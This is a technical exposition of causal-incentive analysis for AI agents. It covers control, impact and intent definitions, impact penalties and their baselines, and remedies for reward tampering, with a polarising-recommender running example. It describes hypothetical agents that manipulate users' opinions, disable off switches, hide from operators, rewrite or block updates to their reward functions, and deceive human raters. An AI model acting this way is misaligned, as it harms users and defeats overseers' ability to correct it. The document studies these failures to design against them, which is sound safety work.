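There are exceptions, some of them important. Suppose calm posts make users extreme when $N$ is 1, 2 or 3, and polarising posts make them extreme when $N$ is 8, 9 or 10. Either way, 30% of users end up extreme. The recommender still polarises to get the extra click, and averages 3.9 clicks. The average stays at 3.9 when its effect on opinion is undone, so it has no control incentive, even though its posts have changed the opinions of 60% of users. The definition compares averages within each decision context, and here the gains and losses cancel. A recommender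 that could see each user's $N$ before choosing would have the incentive.

The arrows also do not show how strong an incentive is. An analyst who knows the functions can compute its size, but the definition requires only that the two expectations differ.

The test also ignores the direction of the difference, so an agent can have a control incentive on a variable even when its influence on that variable lowers its reward. Consider a recommender whose users click three times by default. Polarising posts add three clicks, and an extreme opinion removes three. With the original thresholds, calm posts average $3 - 0.3 = 2.7$ clicks and polarising posts average $6 - 2.4 = 3.6$, so the recommender shows polarising posts. If it showed them but users kept the opinions that calm posts produce, it would average $6 - 0.3 = 5.7$ clicks. Its influence on opinion therefore loses it 2.1 clicks, but it still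 has a control incentive on opinion because 5.7 differs from 3.6.

In reinforcement learning, the graphical test often flags too much to be useful. In a Markov decision process, a directed path runs from the first action through every later state to some reward. For a recommender that runs for 365 days, the test flags the user's opinion on all 364 later days as a possible target of the first day's posts. Even if an analyst splits the state into components, such as the user's opinion and the battery level of the user's phone, the test still flags every component that the agent's actions can affect and that a later reward depends on, directly or indirectly.

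Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of a control incentive on a variable is only practically meaningful if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. If a user's anger and political opinion vary together, for example, a recommender with a control incentive on anger may choose exactly the same posts as one with a control incentive on opinion.

Carey thinks the criterion is most useful when experts know the causal structure but not the strength of each relationship, which is common when they have designed the agent and its objective. If they know less than this, they cannot draw the graph, and if they have plenty of experimental data, they may be able to directly compute the safety property they care about. In some situations no fixed graph is right, because earlier events determine which variables affect which others.

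### When either of two means will do

The numerical definition can miss manipulation that the graphical test would catch. Suppose a recommender can keep a user on the site by making the user angry ($W_1 = 1$) or anxious ($W_2 = 1$). It can do one or the other, or do nothing and leave both at 0. Its utility is

$$U = \max(W_1, W_2).$$

Every optimal policy manipulates the user, because doing nothing earns 0 and making the user either anxious or angry earns 1. But neither emotion is necessary. One optimal policy always makes the user anxious. The test for anger resets only anger, to the value it would have had after doing nothing. Under this policy, that leaves anger at 0 and anxiety unchanged, so utility stays at 1. Even setting anger to 1 would leave utility at 1. A control incentive must hold under every optimal policy, so there is none on anger. The same argument, applied to the policy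 that always makes the user angry, rules out a control incentive on anxiety.

Testing the two emotions together solves this problem. Carey defines the incentive for a set of variables, which are all set to the values they would have had under the alternative decision. If the recommender had done nothing, both emotions would be 0. Setting both to 0 lowers utility from 1 to 0 under every optimal policy, so there is a control incentive on the pair.

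A designer who computes the incentive one variable at a time would therefore find nothing wrong with a system that is certain to manipulate its users. Checking every set of variables is laborious, since 20 variables form more than a million sets. The graphical test avoids this work because a set can have a control incentive only if at least one of its members lies on a path from the decision to utility. Ruling out each variable on the graph therefore rules out every combination. In this example, both anger and anxiety lie on such a path.

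### Several decisions

The definition so far covers a single decision. When an agent makes several, an analyst can study one and hold the policies for the others fixed, but the answer may depend on which policies are chosen. Carey therefore distinguishes four variants, using "A" for all policies of the relevant kind and "E" for at least one.

| Variant | Policies to consider for the other decisions | How many must produce the incentive |
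| --- | --- | --- |
| A-pre-optimal | Any policy | All |
| A-optimal | Parts of optimal policies | All |
| E-optimal | Parts of optimal policies | At least one |
| E-pre-optimal | Any policy | At least one |

His example is a lock with the combination 9–9. The agent sets one digit and then the other, and gets a utility of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If the first digit is 9, the agent has a control incentive on the second, because any other value would leave the lock shut. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so the agent has no such incentive. An optimal agent always starts with 9, so the incentive on the second digit is A-optimal, but it is not A-pre-optimal because a worse policy at the first decision removes it.

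The two-day recommender, by contrast, has an A-pre-optimal incentive on the second day's opinion, which is present even if the recommender hasn't yet learned what to do on the second day. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities that it shows polarising posts on the second day to a moderate and to an extreme user. An extreme opinion then raises the second day's clicks by $3 + p_1 - p_0$, which is at least 2 whatever the second day's policy. The first day's polarising posts create an extreme opinion in 70% of users, so at least 1.4 clicks always flow through that opinion.

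An A-pre-optimal incentive is always A-optimal, an A-optimal one is always E-optimal, and an E-optimal one is always E-pre-optimal. Carey also shows that the graphical test still works in one direction. The test treats every decision except the one under study as an ordinary variable. If no path then runs from that decision through $X$ to utility, none of the four variants can occur.

Holding the other decisions fixed is not always realistic. A control incentive is defined in terms of a hypothetical change to the environment, and Everitt, Fox and colleagues ask why the policies at other decisions would stay the same after such a change. Treating the whole policy as one decision avoids the problem for a single agent, but then the analyst can no longer tell which decision an incentive belongs to.

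### Incentive and intent

A control incentive is a fact about all the optimal policies for a task. People who want to assign blame usually ask the narrower question of why an agent did what it did. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from a rough test, in which an agent who performs an action intends an outcome if the agent would not have performed the action if the action made no difference to that outcome.

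In the trolley problem, someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The person would pull the lever just as readily if the man could escape, so by the rough test they do not intend his death. In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and only hitting the man stops the trolley. Pulling the lever is pointless unless the trolley hits him, so the person intends the collision. Most people judge pulling the lever to be less permissible in the second case.

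If the person's utility is minus the number of deaths, the control incentive does not distinguish these cases. On the ordinary side track, pulling the lever gives a utility of −1, but would give 0 if the man were unharmed. On the loop, pulling it gives −1, but would give −5 if the man were unharmed. What happens to the man changes the utility in both cases, so both have a control incentive on it.

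Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work. In their account, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to collect it, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the neighbour's car that burns with it. Carey gives a compact version for a chosen policy $\pi^*$ and a worse alternative $\pi'$. The agent intends to influence the variables in $Z$ if

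$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{Z_{\pi^*}}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

and no smaller part of $Z$ satisfies the inequality. On the left, the worse policy gets the benefit of the values that $Z$ would take under the chosen one.

For the original recommender, calm posts combined with the opinions that polarising posts produce would average $2 + 0 + 2.4 = 4.4$ clicks, which is still less than 5.4. Opinion alone does not explain the choice of polarising posts, so on the three-node diagram the recommender has a control incentive on opinion but does not intend to influence it.

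Suppose the analyst now adds a node for the extra click that polarising posts earn directly. Fixing both this node and opinion brings calm posts up to 5.4 clicks, while fixing only one brings them to 3.3 or 4.4. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the two together are the reason for the policy, so the influence on opinion becomes intentional. They designed the definition to handle multiple reasons. Their example is a woman who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. But the recommender behaves identically under both diagrams, so whether it "intends" to change opinions depends on how finely the analyst divides its reasons into nodes.

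Carey calls this form of intent "additive", because it gives the worse policy something extra. He also defines a "subtractive" form, which is present if removing the effect on $Z$ from the chosen policy lowers its utility to the level of the worse one. This is closer to a control incentive but stricter. Without its effect on opinion, the recommender drops from 5.4 clicks to 3.3. Any drop is enough for a control incentive, but subtractive intent would require a drop to 2.3, the average for calm posts.

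Intent also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world. They argue that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a specific outcome lacks this property. In their example, a recommender earns the most when a user falls asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" only in that case, because it is the best possible outcome, even though the recommender cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the watching that its addictive videos cause.

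Despite these differences, intent and the control incentive share a graphical criterion. An agent can have a control incentive on a variable, or intend to influence it, only if there is a path from the decision through that variable to utility.

Since an AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, which is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the test agrees with their belief-based definition if the system adapts optimally to every intervention and departs from its default only for a strict gain. One application is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. An agent trained only on such levels kept running to the right even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in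 varied places changed course.

The test is less reliable for language models, because an intervention through the prompt can change more than the outcome it is supposed to guarantee. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. On a naive reading, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or shifted its balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

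### What PyCID automates

The PyCID software library applies the graphical criteria automatically (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021). For a diagram with a single decision, it lists the variables that could have value of information, value of control, a control incentive or a response incentive (an incentive for the decision to depend on the variable). If the diagram includes probabilities as well as arrows, the library also computes optimal policies and the effects of interventions.

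Applied to the fuller recommender diagram, the test shows that the user's original opinions, the system's model of them, the user's opinions after seeing the posts, and clicks could all have value of control. Of the three opinion nodes, only the user's opinions after seeing the posts could have a control incentive, because the posts cannot change the other two.

The 2021 version of PyCID could not compute the size of a control incentive because it did not support structural causal models. It also did not analyse incentives in diagrams with several decisions. The package page for version 0.8 of the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* still describes the incentive functions as checks of graphical criteria. According to ecosyste.ms' *pycid* record from August 2025, the developers last updated the code in September 2023.

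For a model as small as the three-node recommender, an analyst can calculate the expected utility with the library's ordinary tools by splitting the decision, posts, into two nodes, one with an arrow to opinion and the other with an arrow to clicks. Setting the first to calm and the second to polarising gives an expected utility of 3.3 clicks. In larger diagrams, the analyst may also have to duplicate variables between the decision and $X$ if they affect utility by other routes.

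## Testing for side effects

A recommender can change its users' opinions without gaining anything from the change. The short-horizon recommender from earlier, whose posts get credit only for the same day's clicks, has no control incentive on opinion but polarises its users anyway. A designer who ran only the control test would miss this. Carey describes a similar case in which users already prefer to click on persuasive videos, so a recommender will show them whether or not they change anyone's preferences.

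### Impact incentives

Carey's thesis chapter on incentives, joint work with Eric Langlois, Chris van Merwijk, Shane Legg and Tom Everitt, introduces the impact incentive for such cases. The analyst first chooses a baseline policy $\pi'$, a threshold $c$, and a distance function $\delta$ that is zero when two values are equal and positive when they differ. There is an impact incentive on a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

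$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'})\big] > c.$$

Here $W^{\pi}$ is the value of $W$ under policy $\pi$. The noise takes the same values under both policies, so the formula compares each user under $\pi$ with the same user under the baseline.

For the short-horizon recommender, let the baseline be calm posts, and let the distance be 1 if the user's opinion differs and 0 if it doesn't. Polarising posts change the opinions of 70% of users, so the expected distance is 0.7 and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below that. The original recommender, which does benefit from extreme opinions, shows the same posts and also scores 0.7, because the definition doesn't depend on why an optimal policy changes the variable.

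The definition printed in the thesis has two problems. First, it restricts $W$ to variables that do not descend from the decision. This must be a slip, because no decision could affect such a variable and the accompanying theorem requires the opposite. Second, it requires the expected distance to exceed the threshold "for some assignment" of the noise, which mixes an average with a single case. The average is the more useful reading, because if one case were enough, a single user with $N=5$ would put the distance at 1, however rare such users were.

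When impact is measured by comparing users one by one, experiments can't always determine it. In the rival model of the recommender, which no randomised trial could tell apart from the original, polarising posts change the opinions of 90% of users, so the impact is 0.9. Carey suggests using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the distribution of $W$ under the two policies instead, since experiments can reveal both distributions. But this comparison can miss changes in individuals. In the earlier example where 30% of users became extreme under either kind of post, the two distributions are identical, yet 60% of users end up with different opinions under the two policies.

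### The graphical criterion

A diagram with one decision permits an impact incentive on a structure node $W$ if and only if directed paths lead from the decision to $W$ and from the decision to some utility node. The two paths need not share any node except the decision.

To prove that the criterion is sound, suppose one of the paths is missing.

1. If no path leads from the decision to $W$, then $W$ takes the same value under every policy. The distance is zero and cannot exceed the threshold.
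2. If no path leads from the decision to a utility node, all policies have the same expected utility, so all of them are optimal. That includes the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. At least one optimal policy therefore fails the condition.

Completeness holds because, in any diagram that contains both paths, we can let the variables on them copy a decision of 0 or 1, as in the proof for control incentives. Every optimal policy then chooses 1, which makes $W$ equal to 1, while a baseline that always chooses 0 makes $W$ equal to 0. The distance is positive, so some threshold lies below it.

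This criterion flags every structure node that the control test flags, because if a path runs from the decision through a variable to utility, both the variable and the utility descend from the decision. Carey makes the stronger claim that any variable with a control incentive also has an impact incentive. This usually holds in individual models too, given a suitable baseline and threshold, but it can fail when policies tie.

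Suppose a platform must show posts from one of two parties. Users adopt the opinion of whichever party they see, and they click once if the posts match their opinion. Both choices earn one click, so every policy is optimal. There is a control incentive on opinion, because a user who saw one party's posts but held the other party's opinion would not click. But any baseline the analyst picks is also an optimal policy, so there is no impact incentive, even though the platform is certain to shape its users' opinions. If the platform could also show neutral posts that earned no clicks and did not change opinions, showing them would serve as a baseline, and there would be an impact incentive.

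### Side-effect incentives

An impact incentive on a variable with no control incentive is a "side-effect incentive", though the term is not standard. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, discusses value of information, response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives, but has no separate name for this case.

The diagram alone can sometimes settle which incentives are possible:

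| Paths in the diagram | Control incentive | Impact incentive | Can the agent change the variable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the decision through the variable to utility | Possible | Possible | Yes |
| From the decision to the variable and to utility, but not from the variable to utility | Impossible | Possible | Yes |
| From the decision to the variable, but not to utility | Impossible | Impossible | Yes |
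| None from the decision to the variable | Impossible | Impossible | No |

In the second row, which includes the short-horizon recommender, any impact incentive must be a side-effect incentive. In the first row, the analyst needs the functions to tell whether an impact incentive is a side-effect incentive. The recommender that leaves 30% of users extreme whatever it shows belongs in the first row. It has no control incentive on opinion, but its impact is 0.6, so it too has a side-effect incentive.

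The third row is the most misleading. Suppose designers give the recommender a flat score of 2 per visit, whatever it shows. Every policy is then optimal, including the one that always polarises. Training doesn't favour calm posts, so the system's behaviour may depend on its starting point or on chance. Under the criterion, the recommender has no impact incentive, which is correct, but it could still push 70% of its users into extreme opinions.

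An impact incentive can also be absent because one optimal policy among many happens to be harmless, or because the baseline is harmful. If the analyst uses a platform's existing policy as the baseline and that policy already polarises users, a new recommender that does the same has an impact of zero. Only the condition in the last row rules out influence. If the diagram is correct and has no path from the decision to the variable, no policy can affect that variable, whether or not the policy is optimal.

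### Penalising impact

Designers who find an impact incentive can subtract a penalty from the objective:

$$U - \lambda\,\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'}).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much utility the agent will give up to keep $W$ near its baseline value. Carey writes the formula with a plus sign, which would reward impact unless $\lambda$ were negative. He observes that an agent that optimises this objective has the smallest possible impact for the utility it reaches.

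With calm posts as the baseline, the original recommender's expected score is 2.3 for calm posts and $5.4 - 0.7\lambda$ for polarising ones. Calm posts win once

$$\lambda > \frac{3.1}{0.7} \approx 4.4.$$

At any smaller weight the penalty has no effect on behaviour, since a recommender that loses 2.8 points to the penalty but gains 3.1 clicks will polarise just as before. For the short-horizon recommender, polarising posts gain only one click, so a weight of about 1.4 is enough. If a designer set the weight to 2 for that system and later extended its horizon, the same penalty would no longer prevent polarisation.

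The critical weight also depends on the choice of causal model. In the rival model, the individual-level impact is 0.9 and the critical weight falls to about 3.4. At a weight of 4, the two models make opposite predictions about whether the recommender polarises, although they fit the same experimental data.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

This kind of penalty requires designers to name the variable they want to protect. Researchers first studied impact penalties for the harder problem of preventing side effects that nobody had listed. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this problem with a robot that might break a vase while crossing a room. The robot should go around the vase, but a cooking robot should still break eggs to make an omelette. A penalty can allow for both, because avoiding the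 vase takes a little extra time, while avoiding breaking the eggs means failing at the task.

A simple penalty would measure how hard it is for the agent to get back to a baseline state. That gives bad results once any irreversible change has occurred, because breaking one vase incurs the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare how many states remain within reach. Let $R(s;x)$ be the reachability of state $x$ from state $s$. It is 1 if the agent is already at $x$, smaller the more steps it needs, and 0 if it can never get there. The relative reachability penalty for being in state $s$ instead of the baseline state $s'$ is

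$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states.

Suppose a user can only be moderate or extreme, and the measure ignores how many steps it takes to reach a state. If the recommender can make a moderate user extreme but can never reverse the change, polarising the user makes the moderate state unreachable, and the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. If calm posts would eventually make the user moderate again, the penalty is zero. This version of the measure therefore penalises changing the user's opinion only when the change reduces the recommender's options.

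Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea in a method called attainable utility preservation. They assume that designers will notice mistakes and correct the reward function later, so the agent should preserve its ability to pursue whatever the corrected reward turns out to be. Designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could still collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The agent then optimises

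$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas this formula also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues have in mind an agent that would be switched off if it did nothing. Hiding from its operators would increase what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising all change also discourages improvements. A recommender penalised for any change in users' opinions would lose as much reward for calming an extreme user as for polarising a moderate one.

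### The choice of baseline

Both methods compare the agent's situation with a baseline, and a poor baseline can cause bad behaviour. The agent's starting state is the obvious choice, but it rewards the agent for preventing changes that would happen without it. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world in which a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once the sushi is eaten, the agent can no longer return to the starting state, so it has a reason to take the dish off the belt first.

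An inaction baseline avoids this by using the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, but it creates a different problem, called offsetting. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to remove that deviation.

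The third option, stepwise inaction, compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action is then penalized only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its effects later. This baseline misses delayed effects unless the designer also simulates what follows each action. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. The method also depends on inaction being safe. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving a car on a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because doing nothing would cause a crash.

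They compared the baselines with a simple Q-learning agent, averaging over 20 runs. For the discounted version of relative reachability, which counts the number of steps, the results were as follows:

| Environment | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi on a belt | Usually leaves the dish | Takes the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
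| Vase on a belt | Saves the vase | Saves the vase | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Saves the vase |
| Box in the way | Pushes it into a corner for good | Takes the longer, safer route | Takes the longer, safer route | Takes the longer, safer route |

Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the sushi environment and 0.98 in the vase environment, where 1 is the desired behaviour. Those two environments therefore test whether a penalty does harm, and only the box environment shows a penalty improving behaviour. The researchers also chose each penalty's weight by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences. Real designers would not have that score, and they would have little need for a penalty if they could specify it.

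Offsetting can be desirable. A post that Flo summarised for the Alignment Newsletter favours the inaction baseline in some cases, because that baseline handles delayed effects better and rewards an agent for undoing effects that are irrelevant to its task. The task reward would have to be large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task itself. When designers cannot change the task reward and rewards are rare, they could reset the baseline to the last state in which the agent earned a reward.

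### Choosing the weight

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five grid worlds. A hidden score gave 1 point for completing the task and deducted 2 for a side effect. As few as five random auxiliary rewards prevented side effects, which they take as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal usually goes with the ability to pursue others. The version without a model of the environment failed when the task was to leave an off switch alone. If the only auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step the agent remains on, then with their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately makes 250 points attainable. Doing nothing for one step still leaves 249 attainable, because the agent could disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown. The remedy is again to simulate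 what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ was critical here too. Reaching the goal ended the episode and brought every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty was exactly 1 and the agent's net reward for finishing was $1-\lambda$. With any weight above 1, it never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. That works if behaviour changes gradually, but the recommender's behaviour changes abruptly. It shows only calm posts until $\lambda$ falls to about 4.4, and then it polarises everyone it can.

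More recent work sets the weight during use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, identify three limits of attainable utility preservation: it needs the best attainable value for every auxiliary reward, it offers no principled way to choose the weight, and it gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They replace the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and penalise an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default action. After each step they update the weight:

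$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the observed harm, between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is the average level of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 1$, a serious violation raises the weight by 0.95, and 19 harmless steps bring it back down. In the paper's experiments on coding tasks and games, violation rates closely matched the targets.

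The guarantee concerns a long-run average, so it allows for occasional serious harm. It also requires that a sufficiently cautious agent is safe and that someone can observe the harm soon after each action. Someone may be able to observe a bug in code that quickly, but probably not a slow change in a user's political opinions.

### The control incentive that a penalty creates

In the diagram, a penalty on a variable appears as a new utility node with an arrow from that variable. This arrow completes a path from the decision through the variable to utility. Carey notes that this creates a control incentive on the variable the designers wanted to protect, because the agent now gains by keeping it close to its baseline.

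The short-horizon recommender had no control incentive on opinion. With a penalty of weight 2, it scores 2 for calm posts and $3 - 1.4 = 1.6$ for polarising ones, so it shows calm posts. If it showed calm posts but users held the opinions that polarising posts produce, its score would fall to $2 - 1.4 = 0.6$, so the penalty has given it a control incentive on opinion.

In the original recommender, opinion already affected clicks, so the penalty competes with an existing incentive:

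| Weight $\lambda$ | Score for calm posts | Score for polarising posts | Posts it shows | Control incentive on opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.3 | 5.4 | Polarising | Yes, extreme opinions raise the score |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | Polarising | No |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | Polarising | Yes, new extreme opinions lower the score |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | Calm | Yes, new extreme opinions lower the score |

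At a weight of 3, each newly extreme user brings three more clicks and adds three penalty points. Undoing the recommender's effect on opinion would leave the recommender's score at 3.3, so the control incentive disappears. But polarising posts still get an extra click, so the recommender keeps showing them and 70% of users still change their opinion. An engineer who tuned the penalty until the control incentive was gone would therefore stop at a weight that protects no users. At a weight of 5, the control incentive is present, but users keep the opinions they would have had with calm posts.

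How much a designer should worry about the new incentive depends on the baseline and on what else the agent can do. If the baseline is the opinion each user would have had after calm posts, an outside event that changes a user's mind under either policy moves the baseline too, and the recommender gains nothing by resisting the change. If the baseline is a fixed opinion, the recommender has an incentive to suppress news of the event, or to argue users out of conclusions they reached for themselves. Carey thinks such resistance is sometimes desirable, for instance when political content creators are drawing users into extremism and the platform wants its recommender to counter them. Where users should be free to develop new interests, he prefers a path-specific objective, which removes the reward for influencing opinion and lets opinions drift. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*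 (2022) covers this approach.

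## Removing incentives to tamper with reward

The recommender's reward has so far been a fixed formula. In a working system, a program calculates the reward using data from logs, sensors or people, and an agent may be able to influence both. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) apply the control-incentive test to this whole process.

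An agent can tamper with its reward function or with the function's inputs. It tampers with the function if it improperly changes the program that computes reward, or the human feedback that trains that program. It tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program unchanged but gives it false information about the world. For example, a self-driving car would be tampering with the inputs if it found a bug that made its GPS receiver report that it was at the destination, and then stopped driving.

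For the two-day recommender, let $\Theta_1$ be the reward function in use on the second day, $C_1$ the software that records clicks, and $O_1$ the click log. Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs correspond to these two paths:

$$A_0 \to \Theta_1 \to R_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_0 \to C_1 \to O_1 \to R_1.$$

Removing both would still leave the path through the user's opinion, so a recommender with no incentive to tamper could still polarise its users.

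### Optimising the current reward function

The recommender gets 8.4 clicks if it shows polarising posts on both days. Suppose its designers plan to replace the reward function after the first day with one that deducts two points for showing polarising posts. The recommender can accept the update, block it, or rewrite the function so that each click on the second day counts ten times.

If the agent accepts the update, it will show calm posts on the second day and score $3 + 4.4 = 7.4$. It would score 8.4 by blocking the update and $3 + 54 = 57$ by rewriting the function. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent would rewrite the function if it could find that option.

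One remedy is for the agent to judge all future outcomes by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to a 2007 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber for programs that can rewrite their own code. The remedy replaces the arrow from $\Theta_1$ to $R_1$ with one from $\Theta_0$, the first day's function, which is already fixed when the agent acts. The agent then gains nothing by changing the function to count clicks tenfold, because it still values the second day at 5.4.

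However, the new function will also determine what the recommender does on the second day, which leaves the path $A_0 \to \Theta_1 \to A_1 \to R_1$. An agent that foresees this has an incentive to preserve its current goals. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a second version that plans as if its current function will determine all its later actions, which also removes the arrow from $\Theta_1$ to $A_1$ in the agent's planning model.

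| How the recommender plans | Accept the update | Block the update | Count clicks tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | 7.4 | 8.4 | 57 |
| Uses its current function and foresees its change in behaviour | 7.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Uses its current function and ignores the change | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The third recommender has no control incentive on its reward function, but it is also indifferent between the three options, so it has no reason to avoid blocking the update. It would take an action that earned an extra click even if that action corrupted the reward function as a by-product.

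These conclusions depend on other arrows being absent from the causal diagram. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise an agent might change its function to convince others that it will cooperate. The current function must also depend only on states of the world, not on which reward function comes later. For the version of the agent that foresees its change in behaviour, the function must also carry no information about how the world works, or the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

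The foresighted agent protects its reward function from accidental changes but also resists correction, while the other agent allows both accidental changes and corrections. The better choice depends on which risk worries the designers more. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave like the second agent and some variants of Sarsa like the first. This is consistent with Langlois and Everitt's off-switch results.

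### Making the learned reward uninfluenceable

An agent that ignores future corrections cannot prepare for them. Another approach lets the agent plan for corrections but gives it a learning target it cannot change.

In direct learning, the agent treats the reward function its users intend as a hidden fact about the world, and whatever they do or say as evidence about it. The reward depends on the hidden fact, and the causal diagram has no arrow from the evidence to the reward. Under assumptions like those above, the agent's only remaining incentive is to make the evidence more informative. That could mean asking users early on, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it could also mean forcefully interrogating them.

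This design relies heavily on the designer's model of how evidence relates to intentions. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn that relationship from data. If the model is wrong, the agent may treat a valid correction as uninformative.

The other design uses the reward function that users would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. This function comes from a hypothetical world that the agent's real actions do not affect. Designers no longer have to specify how evidence relates to intentions, but the agent must predict that hypothetical world. The agent may also ignore a real correction that its users would not have made under the safe policy. As in the first design, it still has an incentive to gather information.

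Neither design ensures that the intended reward is a good one. Suppose a direct learner treats the planned two-point deduction as an accurate reflection of its designers' wishes and applies it to both days. Showing polarising posts on the first day and calm ones on the second scores $1 + 4.4 = 5.4$, while showing calm posts on both days scores $2 + 2.3 = 4.3$. The recommender still shows polarising posts on the first day because the designers' reward function counts the clicks that extreme opinions bring.

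### Protecting the inputs

A reward function that is secure from tampering can still receive false input, such as a falsified click log. Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. The first bases the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, so that the function can withhold reward after any sign of tampering. This changes how the reward function uses its inputs but removes no arrow from the causal diagram. A suitable function must exist if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, since the function could reward only that policy. But a designer who could write such a function could usually just program the policy.

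The second remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, rewards the agent for what it believes about the world. It replaces the direct arrow from observations to reward with one from the agent's beliefs. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its own camera does not believe it has found a diamond, so it gets no reward for doing this.

The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent must not gain from altering the model that produces them. An agent may have an incentive to preserve that model if it foresees changes in its own behaviour, but not if it ignores them. The causal diagram also still contains a path from the camera to the reward, because observations affect beliefs. The argument that the agent has no incentive to tamper therefore depends on how it forms its beliefs, which the diagram does not show.

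When people supply the reward, the causal path from an agent's behaviour to its reward runs through them. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues note that a human rater must see the agent's behaviour before judging it, so the agent may have a control incentive on the rater. Giving the rater an AI assistant may make manipulation harder, but the path through the rater remains, and the agent also gains an incentive to deceive the assistant. Similarly, tools that let the rater inspect the agent's internal computations give the agent an incentive to obscure those computations.

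### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a remedy on learning systems in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their agent learns from approval, a score for how good an action is in the long run, and optimises only the immediate score. At each step it draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and learns only from the approval it requests for the other.

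Suppose a good action deserves an approval score of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to the agent's next score. An ordinary learner receives 10 for tampering and 1 for the good action. If a decoupled learner carries out each action half the time, the bonus adds 5 on average to the score for either query. The average scores are then 6 for the good action and 5 for tampering, so the learner correctly comes to prefer the good action.

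The general argument uses policy gradients, a method that directly adjusts the probabilities of actions. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of the queried action $k$ in state $s$, and $c$ the corruption that the executed action causes. The expected update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

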